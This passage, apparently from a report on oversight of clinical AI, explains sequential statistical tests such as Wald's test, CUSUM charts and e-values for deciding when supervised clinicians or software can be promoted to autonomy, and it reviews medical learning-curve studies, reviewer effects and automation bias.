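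Medical papers often apply Wald's test under the name CUSUM. In *Learning curve of i-gel insertion in novices using a cumulative sum analysis*, a study of an airway device, each failure raises the score by 1 − *S* and each success lowers it by *S*, with upper and lower limits taken from Wald's formulas. For rates of 1 and 3 percent, *S* would be 0.018 and the limits about 2.63 in each direction. These are the same scores as above, divided by 1.119 and with their signs reversed. The polyp study by Yang and colleagues used the same logic, passing trainees once their whole record was nine times as likely at the acceptable rate as at the unacceptable one. These tests differ from a true CUSUM, which has an extra feature that changes its error rates.

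### Charts with a barrier at zero

E. S. Page published the original CUSUM in 1954 for factories, where a machine that has been working properly may start to go wrong. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, give its formula:

*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

*X* is the running score, which starts at zero, and *W* is the score for the latest case. Page's chart uses the same scores as Wald's test with the signs reversed, so at rates of 1 and 3 percent a failure adds 1.099 and a success subtracts 0.0204. When *X* reaches the limit, *h*, the chart signals that performance has deteriorated.

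The barrier at zero keeps a good past record from hiding a recent decline. After 1,000 cases with ten failures, a score without the barrier would stand at about −9.2, and even eight failures in a row would not bring it back to zero. Gomon and colleagues describe this problem in hospital audits that repeatedly compare average results over overlapping periods. Several good years give a hospital a buffer that can make the audit miss a decline. With Page's barrier, a score that has been at zero for years responds to new failures as quickly as it did on the first day.

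A chart based on the assumption that performance is good is a poor way to decide whether a beginner is ready. It may signal early on, when beginners naturally fail often, and the lack of a signal could simply mean that there have been too few cases. Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, therefore reversed this assumption with the learning-curve CUSUM, or LC-CUSUM. It starts from the assumption that performance is inadequate and signals when the record shows that it has become adequate. Their general version tests whether performance is within a margin, δ, on either side of a target. In the usual medical version, successes raise the score, failures lower it, and the score again can't fall below zero.

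A Danish simulator programme for trainees learning to repair broken hips shows how the margin determines the scores. Rölfing, Jensen and Paltved (2020), in *HipSim*, set the adequate failure rate at 10 percent and the margin at 5 percentage points. A success adds ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.057, a failure subtracts 0.405, and the limit is 0.74. They rounded the scores to +1 and −7 and the limit to 13 so trainees could follow the test without a calculator. A trainee passes after 13 successes in a row.

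The following example runs both charts on the same 13 cases. It uses an acceptable failure rate of 10 percent, an unacceptable rate of 30 percent and, for illustration, a limit of 2 for each chart. These rates give each success a weight of 0.251 and each failure a weight of 1.099.

| Case | Result | LC-CUSUM | Page's CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Success | 0.25 | 0.85 |
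| 3 | Failure | 0 | 1.95 |
| 4 | Success | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 5 | Success | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 6 | Success | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| 7 | Success | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| 8 | Success | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| 9 | Success | 1.51 | 0.44 |
| 10 | Success | 1.76 | 0.19 |
| 11 | Success | 2.01 (competent) | 0 |
| 12 | Failure | – | 1.10 |
| 13 | Failure | – | 2.20 (deteriorated) |

Page's chart almost signals at case 3, before the performer has had much chance to learn. The LC-CUSUM does not count the two early failures and signals competence after eight straight successes. A supervisor would then normally stop the LC-CUSUM and start Page's chart from zero. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* (Waldstein, Bouché and colleagues, 2021) made this switch for two trainees choosing the size of hip implants. In this section's example, Page's chart signals after two more failures.

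Without a barrier, the learner's score would have been −1.95 after case 3, and the test could not have declared competence before case 19. The barrier is reasonable for a person, because failures in the first week are weak evidence about someone who has practised for months. But a fixed version of an AI system doesn't learn from its supervised cases, so its early failures are as informative as its later ones. The barrier stops counting them anyway and in effect restarts the test, much like the rule that restarts the count after each failure. Wald's test is therefore the better choice for software that stays the same. If the developer changes the software during the supervised period, an LC-CUSUM would also carry the old version's points over to the new one.

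### Choosing the limit

Wald's formula gives the wrong limit for a chart with a barrier. Suppose a committee ran an LC-CUSUM at failure rates of 1 and 3 percent but kept Wald's promotion limit of 2.944. A system that fails 3 percent of the time would have about a one in five chance of promotion within 520 cases. If the chart kept running, the system would earn promotion after roughly 1,750 cases on average.

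Raising the limit delays false signals but can't eliminate them. Even a very bad system has some chance of a run of successes long enough to reach any given limit, and the barrier lets it start over indefinitely. Page's chart will likewise eventually give a false alarm about a good surgeon, when enough failures happen close together. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) notes that the probability of an alarm approaches 100 percent as a chart gets longer. An error rate for either chart therefore means little without the number of cases it covers.

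The traditional measure of a limit is the average run length, the average number of cases before the chart signals. Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 heart operations at a British centre and chose a limit of 4.5 for their chart to detect rising death rates. If performance stayed acceptable, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, it would signal after 215 patients on average. A higher limit would raise both figures. As *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains, choosing a limit means balancing false alarms against slow detection.

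Averages can mislead here because run lengths are very uneven. If false alarms come at a roughly constant rate, a chart with an average run length of 9,600 has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm within the first 960 patients. Hubig and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the probability of a false alarm over a set number of cases, and they find the limit by simulation:

1. Simulate many sequences of the planned length at the acceptable failure rate. They used 100,000.
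2. Run the chart on each sequence without a limit and note its highest score.
3. For a 5 percent false-alarm probability, set the limit at the score that only 5 percent of the sequences exceed.

To set an LC-CUSUM limit, the committee would simulate the unacceptable rate instead, because it wants to control false promotions. It would then run the same limit at the acceptable rate to see how many good systems pass. Waldstein and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of 120 cases and chose a limit of 1.63. At that limit, 94 percent of trainees with a 15 percent failure rate would pass, as would 10 percent of those with a 30 percent failure rate. For the Page's chart that followed, a limit of 4.295 would catch 96 percent of trainees with a 30 percent failure rate and raise false alarms for about 6 percent of those with a 15 percent failure rate.

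With very few cases, there may be no suitable limit. Hubig and colleagues give the example of a hospital with seven cases a year and an expected failure rate of 1.25 percent. A single failure triggered an alarm on its chart, so the false-alarm rate exceeded the target.

A committee should also check which failure rate a published error figure refers to. Rölfing and colleagues report that over 50 attempts their test would pass 91 percent of adequate trainees and 12 percent of inadequate ones. The 12 percent applies to a trainee who fails about 30 percent of the time, even though the test's scores compare failure rates of 10 and 15 percent. With scores of +1 and −7 and a limit of 13, a trainee who fails 15 percent of the time has about a 70 percent chance of passing within 50 attempts. The test may be good enough for a simulator, where the next stage is supervised surgery, but it would be a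 poor basis for ending supervision.

### Adjusting for hard cases

All the charts so far treat every failure alike, although some cases are much harder than others. At Steiner and colleagues' heart centre, the predicted risk of death ranged from 2.5 percent for the healthiest patients to 86 percent for the sickest. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 6.6 percent overall, and an ordinary CUSUM signalled that they were outperforming everyone else. But they operated on easier patients, and when an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the centre counted the case as the senior surgeon's. After adjustment for risk, the trainees were doing about as well as expected. The adjustment also removed a signal of poor results for one experienced surgeon.

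The adjustment replaces the two fixed failure rates with a predicted risk for each patient, *p*, and asks whether the odds of failure are some multiple, *R*, of what the prediction implies. The odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. In Page's chart the scores become:

failure: ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)), success: ln(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*))

When the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 2.5 percent risk adds 0.67 to the score and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a risk of about 54 percent, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. At the same rate of false alarms, these scores detected a doubling of the odds after 215 patients on average, compared with 485 for a chart that simply adds up observed minus expected deaths.

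A promotion test can use the same scores with the signs reversed. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1 percent for routine renewals and 10 percent for much harder cases, and tripling the odds of failure is unacceptable. A success adds 0.020 in a routine renewal and 0.182 in a hard case, about nine times as much. A failure subtracts 1.08 in a routine renewal and 0.92 in a hard case. A company therefore gains little by filling the supervised period with easy cases.

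Adjusting for difficulty makes comparisons between surgeons fairer, but it doesn't make a hard case safer for the patient. If the committee wouldn't accept a 10 percent failure rate without review, it should keep reviewing cases that fail that often instead of adjusting for them. It also matters who estimates the difficulty. Steiner and colleagues point out that the standard risk score for heart surgery deliberately omits how technically difficult a patient's arteries are to operate on, because a surgeon could exaggerate this, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than predicted. An AI company that rated the difficulty of its own cases could do the same.

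### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Wald's test lets the committee check the score after every case, but it assumes the committee will continue until the score reaches a limit. In practice, money may run out first, or a company may ask for another month. Statisticians have recently developed anytime-valid tests, whose error guarantee holds whenever and for whatever reason people stop. These tests rely on e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

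Suppose a sceptic believes the software fails 3 percent of the time, and a gambler bets $1 that it does better. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 0.99/0.97 = 1.0206, and each failure divides it by three. If the sceptic is right, the average multiplier is 0.97 × 1.0206 + 0.03 × 0.333 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, which *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) sets out, then limits the chance of the $1 ever growing to $20 to 1 in 20. If the committee promotes the software when the gambler's money reaches $20, it has at most a 5 percent chance of promoting software that fails 3 percent of the time, even if supervision goes on forever.

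The gambler's money equals Wald's likelihood ratio. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this test is Wald's test without the lower limit. A record with no failures passes at case 147 instead of 145, and software that fails 1 percent of the time takes about 325 cases on average to pass. The guarantee also covers every failure rate above 3 percent, because the gambler tends to lose money at those rates. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that in problems of this kind, the best single bet against a range of rates is the bet against the rate at the edge of that range. In the coin simulation from *Bayes with No Shame*, five ordinary tests had a false-positive rate of 16.5 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for an e-value test that allowed a look after every toss.

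E-values are also easy to combine. If two hospitals supervise the same version on unrelated patients, the committee can multiply their e-values. If the results may be related, it can average the e-values instead. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that averaging is valid however dependent the e-values are. With $30 at one hospital and $12 at the other, the average of $21 would be enough for promotion.

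The corresponding interval is a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that all contain the true failure rate with a stated probability, usually 95 percent. To build one, the committee imagines a separate gambler betting against each possible failure rate and discards a rate once its gambler has reached $20. The freedom to stop at any time makes the bound looser. After 250 clean cases, the ordinary upper bound is 1.2 percent. If the gamblers spread their bets evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100 percent, the confidence sequence gives 3.4 percent. If they concentrate on low rates, using the Beta(1, 49) prior from the earlier cost calculation, it gives 1.9 percent. A badly chosen prior makes this bound looser but, unlike in a Bayesian calculation, doesn't invalidate it.

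Researchers have begun to use these methods for decisions about AI. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) applies a confidence sequence to robots that keep retraining themselves. To decide whether to keep a new version, it compares results in pairs and sets each bet using only earlier pairs, as a fair game requires. *E-valuator* (2025) monitors an AI agent during a single task and raises an alarm if the final answer is likely to be wrong, while controlling the rate of false alarms. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), one component generates answers and another scores them, and the system releases an answer once the evidence for it reaches the threshold. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose each new test case based on earlier results, which would invalidate many ordinary tests.

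None of these four methods determines when people can stop reviewing a system's cases, though the same mathematics would apply. Clinical practice is far behind these methods. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

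The guarantee depends on the game being fair, and real data can break that condition. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested anytime-valid alarms on real streams of forecasts, where the theory's assumptions about the data did not hold. One type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running the actual monitoring software on data known to be clean and counting how often it raises an alarm.

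In a promotion test, related failures are more likely to produce a false pass than a false alarm. Suppose a drug database is out of date on three days in every hundred, and the software gets every renewal wrong on those days and none wrong on the others. Its overall failure rate is 3 percent. If failures were independent, the software would have a 1.2 percent chance of completing 145 cases without a failure. If a busy service collects all 145 cases on a single day, that chance rises to 97 percent. The committee should therefore spread the supervised cases over weeks, even if the software could complete them in an hour.

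## What CUSUM charts of clinicians have shown

Doctors' training records show how CUSUM charts behave on real cases. The more useful studies count successes and failures against limits set beforehand. Many other papers chart operating time instead, and their case numbers are much less informative than they seem.

### One trainee's 383 examinations

Flexible cystoscopy is an examination of the bladder with a thin, bendable telescope. MacKenzie and Aning (2016), in *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy*, followed a junior doctor who had never used an endoscope and who did 419 supervised examinations in seven months. They left out cases in which disease prevented a complete examination and charted the other 383. The trainee failed 38 percent of the examinations in the first third, 13 percent in the second and 6 percent in the last.

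In 2000 a British working party had recommended at least 60 supervised examinations, but this trainee was far from competent by then. On the chart, a 5 percent failure rate was acceptable and 15 percent was unacceptable. The trainee would count as competent once the score crossed two successive control lines in the right direction. It crossed one at case 118, then several in the wrong direction, and didn't cross two in a row in the right direction until case 286. If the hospital had stopped supervising at the first crossing, the trainee would have failed with about 13 percent of the next 130 or so patients.

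MacKenzie and Aning also charted the steps of the examination separately. For three of them they used much stricter limits of 1 and 3 percent, and the trainee reached competence at cases 221, 224 and 229. But at those limits even a trainee who never failed would need 216 cases to cross two lines, so these numbers come mostly from the limits, as does the minimum of 19 for polyp removal. The limits came from a questionnaire that 13 of 65 consultants completed. The hardest step was finding the openings of the ureters, the tubes from the kidneys. Its limits were 5 and 15 percent, so a flawless trainee would have passed at case 40. This trainee took 279 cases, which does reflect how hard the step was to learn.

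### A signal from a poor record

Eisenberg, Alcazar and colleagues (2017), in *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training*, charted the performance of a sonographer who had done more than 10,000 general scans and was learning to map deep endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows into other organs. They judged her scans against what surgeons found when they operated, using an LC-CUSUM chart with an acceptable failure rate of 10 percent and an unacceptable rate of 25 percent.

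| Site | Chart signalled at scan | Correct in all 94 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cysts | 20 | 100% |
| Bladder | 26 | 98.9% |
| Space between womb and rectum | 31 | 92.5% |
| Vagina | 32 | 95.7% |
| Bowel | 38 | 94.7% |
| Uterosacral ligaments | 44 | 64.9% |

She made no mistakes about ovarian cysts, so the 20 scans in the first row are the minimum the chart required. She made one mistake about the bladder, in the fifth scan, and the chart signalled 21 scans later.

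The last row is more worrying. She was wrong about the uterosacral ligaments, which support the womb, in 33 of 94 women (35 percent). That is well above the unacceptable limit, yet the chart signalled proficiency at scan 44. To trigger the signal, she needed a run of about 20 scans with hardly a mistake, so she must have been wrong in at least 45 percent of the rest. If she had been right 65 percent of the time throughout, the chance of such a run by scan 44 would have been well under 1 percent. Perhaps those patients were easier, or the chart contains an error. Eisenberg and colleagues say that scar tissue often hid the ligaments and that the mistakes did not change the operations. Even so, the chart would have badly misled a committee that stopped checking at scan 44. Comparing the plain failure rates before and after the signal would have revealed the problem.

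The sonographer examined 250 women, but because her scans were judged against surgery, the record includes only the 94 who had surgery at that hospital. Sixty percent of those 94 had the most severe stage of disease, so the chart provides little evidence of how well she scanned women with milder disease.

### How much trainees differ

Larger studies show how much trainees differ. British trainees record their endoscopies in a national electronic portfolio. In *Trainee Colonoscopists Acquire Competency at Different Rates*, Ward, Mohammed and colleagues ran an LC-CUSUM on 265 trainees' records to find when each could reach the end of the colon unaided in at least 90 percent of procedures. Only 39 had met this standard. Many of the others may have done too few procedures to show it, but even among trainees with more than 250 procedures, only 47 percent had met it. Those who did more colonoscopies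 each month were more likely to do so.

The British benchmark for certification was 200 colonoscopies, which Ward, Mohammed and Walt (2014) still considered a reasonable minimum in *An analysis of the learning curve to achieve competency at colonoscopy*. The requirement for examining the stomach is also 200 procedures, and it works much better there than for colonoscopy. Ward, Hancox and Mohammed (2017) found in *The learning curve to achieve satisfactory completion rates in upper GI endoscopy* that more than 90 percent of trainees had reached a 95 percent completion rate by 200 procedures.

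The number of cases trainees need varies widely, even within a single hospital. In the conventional group of *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, the fastest trainee passed the CUSUM test after 85 cases and the slowest after 205.

The pass rate also depends on how much help still counts as success. Wani, Keswani and colleagues, in *A Prospective Multicenter Study Evaluating Learning Curves and Competence in Endoscopic Ultrasound*, analysed 20 trainees who were learning ERCP, the procedure on the bile ducts. Supervisors graded every case after the first 25. In the main analysis, a trainee who needed a few spoken hints still succeeded. A stricter analysis allowed no help at all. The share of trainees who reached competence was:

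| Skill | Few hints allowed | No help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a stent | 93% | 64% |
| Entering the intended duct, all patients | 68% | 32% |
| Entering through an untouched opening | 18% | 0% |
| Cutting the opening wider | 67% | 0% |
| Technical skill overall | 60% | 25% |

The stricter column is the relevant one for autonomy, because nobody will be there to give hints. Reviewers of software may likewise make small corrections and record the case as a success. Such a case may be good evidence that the software is useful, but it is a failure if the uncorrected decision would have been unsafe.

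Supervisors also influenced the failure rate by deciding when to take over. They gave trainees an average of under six minutes to enter an untouched opening, and Wani and colleagues accept that more trainees might have passed with more time. The limit was reasonable for patients' sake, but some attempts recorded as failures might have succeeded without it.

All the trainees who answered the final questionnaire felt comfortable doing ERCP alone, and the follow-up of trainees into independent practice, described earlier, gives some support for their confidence. Wani, Keswani and Han (2018), in *Competence in Endoscopic Ultrasound and Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography*, report that the doctors followed up entered the intended duct in 94.9 percent of procedures, although not all had shown competence by the end of training. A chart that hasn't signalled competence is therefore weak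 evidence that someone is unfit. But the 94.9 percent is for duct entry overall, which can hide trouble with untouched openings. In the earlier group, most trainees had passed on the overall measure, but only three of 17 had passed on untouched openings.

### One trainee, two reference standards

Waldstein and colleagues asked two trainees to choose the socket size for an artificial hip from the X-rays of 120 patients. One was a medical student who had never done this, and the other was a resident who had planned about 200 hips. A choice within one size of the correct one counted as a success. The researchers ran the LC-CUSUM twice, first taking the size in the senior surgeon's plan as correct and then the size the surgeon implanted.

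| | Student | Resident |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient against the surgeon's plan | Case 94 | Case 66 |
| Proficient against the implanted socket | Not within 120 | Case 103 |
| Failures against the plan, first 50 and last 50 | 13 and 7 | 9 and 7 |
| Failures against the socket, first 50 and last 50 | 12 and 13 | 10 and 10 |

The student steadily improved at matching the surgeon's plan but not at predicting the socket. Over the whole series the two success rates were close, at 80 and 77 percent, so an overall average would have hidden this difference. The resident did not get better at predicting the socket either, but still eventually passed on the chart because the failure rate in the last 50 cases was 20 percent, between the acceptable 15 percent and the unacceptable 30 percent.

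After each choice, the trainees saw the surgeon's plan but not which socket the patient received. Waldstein and colleagues rightly conclude that feedback helps people learn, but the student's record also suggests that a learner can pick up a teacher's habits without getting closer to the right answer. The plan was a reasonable standard, since it was within one size of the implanted socket in 94 percent of patients.

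An AI company that tunes its software on reviewers' verdicts could produce the same pattern. The software would learn what those reviewers approve, so the agreement rate would rise, but patients might be no better off. A committee could detect this by having a separate panel judge some of the supervised cases and never sharing that panel's verdicts with the company.

### Charts that measure operating time

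Most learning-curve papers in surgery chart the duration of operations instead of complications, because complications are rare and every operation has a duration. *Learning curve for endoscopic retrograde appendicitis therapy*, for example, includes no chart of successes and failures because there were too few complications.

The target in these charts is usually the average operating time of the whole series. For each case, the researcher subtracts that average from the operating time and adds the result to a running sum. The sum rises when operations take longer than average and falls when they take less time. Many papers report the peak as the point where the surgeon became competent.

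Deviations from an average cancel out, so the sum always returns to zero at the last case. If the early cases are slower than the later ones, it has to rise first and then fall, whatever the surgeon's standard. Suppose each operation takes five minutes less than the one before. The table shows the running sum if the researcher stops after six cases and if the researcher stops after ten:

| Case | Minutes | Sum, six cases | Sum, ten cases |
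|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 95 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 22.5 (peak) | 52.5 |
| 4 | 85 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 12.5 | 62.5 (peak) |
| 6 | 75 | 0 | 60 |
| 7 | 70 | – | 52.5 |
| 8 | 65 | – | 40 |
| 9 | 60 | – | 22.5 |
| 10 | 55 | – | 0 |

The two charts cover the same operations, but the surgeon becomes "competent" at case 3 in one and at case 5 in the other. A surgeon who took an hour longer over every case, or who injured every second patient, would get the same curve.

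Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, used the records of 3,317 surgeons to show that the peak of a CUSUM chart can move later when more cases are charted. They work for the robot maker Intuitive and took the times from its logs, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They grouped surgeons by their speed over their first 20 cases and charted each group's average times. For prostate removal, the peak came between cases 17 and 24 when they charted the first 50 cases, and between cases 35 and 49 when they charted the first 100. The peak also moved later in every group for the other two operations they studied.

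The height of the curve can mislead too. For most of the prostate series, one group's curve was higher than a slower-starting group's, which looks like worse performance, but the group with the higher curve had shorter operations on average. Lin and colleagues point out that the original CUSUM used a target from outside the data.

The peak may have little to do with safety, as a series of 50 kidney operations shows. In *How many cases are required to achieving early proficiency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied one surgeon who removed kidney tumours with a robot without clamping the kidney's blood supply. They gave each case a pass or fail for operating time, blood loss, length of stay and complications. For the first three, a pass meant doing better than the series average. They measured every result against the series' own failure rate, so this sum also returns to zero.

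The CUSUM chart peaked at case 24, which the researchers took as the point of competence. Average operating time fell from 134 minutes before that point to 115 afterwards, and patients went home a day sooner. There was one significant complication in the first phase and two in the second. The number of patients with clean tumour margins, preserved kidney function and no significant complication was 22 of 24 in the first phase and 21 of 26 in the second. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The surgeon had already done more than 100 robotic operations and may well have been safe from the start, but fifty cases are too few to tell, and the peak is not evidence either way.

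### Case numbers offered for credentialing

Some researchers propose using such numbers to decide who may operate. Fu, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic‐assisted laparoscopic ureteral reimplantation using the LUAA technique*, report on 125 children whose urine flowed back from the bladder towards the kidneys. One surgeon operated on all of them over 17 years. The researchers charted the surgeon's operating times against their average and put competency at case 28 and mastery at case 99. They suggest their findings can guide training and credentialing.

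They also scanned the children after surgery, so the chart can be compared with results. The operation worked in 19 of the first 25 children, 23 of the next 27 and 67 of the last 73. It was therefore still failing in about one child in seven around the time the chart showed competency, while Fu and colleagues give a success rate above 95 percent for traditional open surgery. All four serious complications were among the last 73 children. That could be chance, and the surgeon may have taken on harder cases by then, but a chart of operating time couldn't have shown whether complications were increasing.

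The series also leaves out three children whose operations the surgeon had to convert to open surgery, one because of an injured blood vessel and one because of an injured ureter. These were among the clearest failures. The record used to decide whether an AI system earns autonomy would similarly overstate its performance if it left out cases that the system abandoned or a reviewer had to take over.

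Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The low-profile loop titanium plate system for acromioclavicular joint dislocation*, used the chart to choose which patients to count. They considered the surgeons "proficient" after five shoulder operations, so they excluded those five before comparing the new plate with an older one. They found two complications among the remaining 77 patients and 11 among the 97 with the older plate. Excluding the first cases may be fair for measuring how well the plate works when experienced surgeons use it, but a hospital deciding whether to introduce it also needs to know what happened to the first five patients.

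Names such as "mastery" can be especially misleading. In *Starting up a cementless Oxford medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty practice*, the mastery phase began around case 130, when operations started to take slightly longer. The name of a method can also mislead, so a committee has to read a paper's methods section before using its number. *Learning curve for biportal endoscopic posterior cervical foraminotomy* reports an LC-CUSUM, but its target is the average operating time, and it defines the acceptable failure rate as the probability of wrongly calling a trainee competent, which is a different quantity.

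### What the reviews found

Reviews have found that CUSUM studies often differ in what they measure. Brucchi, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning curve of robotic-assisted transabdominal preperitoneal inguinal hernia repair (r-TAPP)*, found seven CUSUM studies of one robotic hernia operation, covering 1,361 patients. The turning points ranged from 12 to 138 cases. Some studies timed the whole operation and others only the part at the robot's console, and one adjusted the times for repairs on both sides. The highest figure came from a study that also charted complications. Brucchi and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and did not pool the results.

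They also recommend calling the turning point "operative-time stabilisation" and keeping "proficiency" for a combination of speed, safety and long-term results. The distinction matters because reaching the turning point sooner does not necessarily mean learning faster. In one of their seven studies, a trainee's times stabilised after 20 cases and an expert's after 35, yet the trainee's later operations took a median of 65 minutes, about as long as the expert's early ones, at 67.

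*Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* describes similar confusion in bowel surgery. Some researchers set the threshold at the first bend in the curve, others wait for a plateau, and some judge it by eye. Lin and colleagues report that published figures for prostate removal range from 40 to 1,000 cases across robotic, keyhole and open surgery. Surgeons' experience and patients' health explain some of that range, but nobody can say how much when the definitions differ so widely.

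### Charts that could support promotion

A chart can support a promotion decision if it includes every case, counts failures that matter to patients, and compares them with limits from outside the record. The committee also needs to know how often a performer failing at the unacceptable rate would pass. The bladder study meets most of these conditions for its one trainee. The ligament result shows why a committee should still check the plain failure rate before acting on a signal.

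*Assessing the learning curve of robot-assisted total mesorectal excision* charted time and safety separately for seven surgeons performing robotic surgery for rectal cancer. The limits for complications and for the quality of the removed tissue came from published results, and none of the surgeons ever crossed them. The charts of operating time, available for five of the surgeons, signalled between cases 12 and 35. A committee that saw only the time charts would think the surgeons became ready at that stage, although the safety charts had shown no sign of trouble before then. The lack of a signal on the safety charts doesn't prove that the surgeons were ready either.

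Charts of operating time are still useful for planning theatre lists or for finding when a team's work changed. The nearest equivalent for software would be a chart of how long physicians spend reviewing each renewal. If review gets quicker, the sum will peak and then fall, and a company could present the peak as the moment its system became reliable. But the chart would look the same if reviewers sped up because they were bored or had started approving without reading. To tell which had happened, the committee would have to put some known bad renewals in the queue and see whether the reviewers still catch them.

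## Making the supervised record predict unsupervised performance

The fixed plans and the sequential tests both assume that reviewers log every failure, and that after promotion the software will meet similar cases and handle them the same way. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation, so the record usually consists of people's judgments. When reviewers prevent harm or overlook mistakes, the software can look safer than it is.

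### Harm that the reviewer prevents

Suppose the software makes a harmful mistake in 5 percent of cases and the reviewing physician stops 90 percent of those mistakes, so 0.5 percent of patients are harmed. If a committee granted the software autonomy based on these patients' outcomes, the rate of harm would rise to 5 percent because the physician would no longer be catching its mistakes.

Real reviewers can make almost as large a difference. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Ending that review would make the errors about eight times as common.

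The committee should therefore count a stopped mistake as a failure even though the patient was fine. That still leaves some guesswork about how much harm the mistake would have done. Developers of driverless cars try to reduce this guesswork by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

In shadow mode, the software runs on real cases, but nobody acts on its decisions, and ideally the clinicians never see them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model this way that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On cases held back from the training data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, which means it would rank a kidney that needed surgery as riskier than one that didn't 90 percent of the time.

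Kwong and colleagues then ran the model in their clinic for five months as a silent trial, without showing clinicians the results. The score fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files, while the clinic's new images were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and the retrained model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

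Hiding the predictions also kept them from influencing the reference standard, which was whether the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated on some children because the model predicted surgery, and those predictions would then have counted as correct. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid its software's output from radiologists, partly to prevent this kind of influence.

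The value of shadow mode depends on how well the system's outputs are checked. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical facts on site. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed, but according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a project team linked to the review is now writing some and would like the trials to become mandatory.

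Even a careful silent trial misses whatever depends on people using the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly show whether software reduces workload or reporting time. If the software works in several steps, the trial also can't show how it would handle the results of its own choice when the physician chooses differently, because the case then follows the physician's course.

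A committee can measure the reviewer's contribution more directly by randomizing when review happens. For decisions that are easy to undo, a physician could review a random half before they take effect and the other half a few days afterwards. Harm in the second group shows how the software performs alone. If the true harm rates were 0.5 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, roughly 200 cases per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about 2,100 per group.

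The assignment has to be random because physicians who chose which cases to review would pick the worrying ones, leaving easier cases in the unreviewed group and making the system look safer than it is. Patients in the unreviewed group bear some of the risk of promoting the system too early. That may be acceptable for a 30-day renewal of a blood-pressure tablet, but hardly for an anticoagulant.

### Errors that the reviewer misses

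If reviewers notice only 60 percent of errors and record the rest as successes, software that fails 5 percent of the time will have a recorded failure rate of 3 percent. Under the plan that allows at most four failures in 181 cases, the chance of promoting this software rises from 5 percent to 37 percent.

Sixty percent may be generous. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, although participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39 percent. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, while people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

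Participants also rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they left the defect in place. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A committee should therefore give no weight to reviewers' confidence, but could reasonably worry if review times fall.

The tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

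| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so these figures may not carry over to a real product. But the figures suggest that appointing senior reviewers will reduce the problem without solving it.

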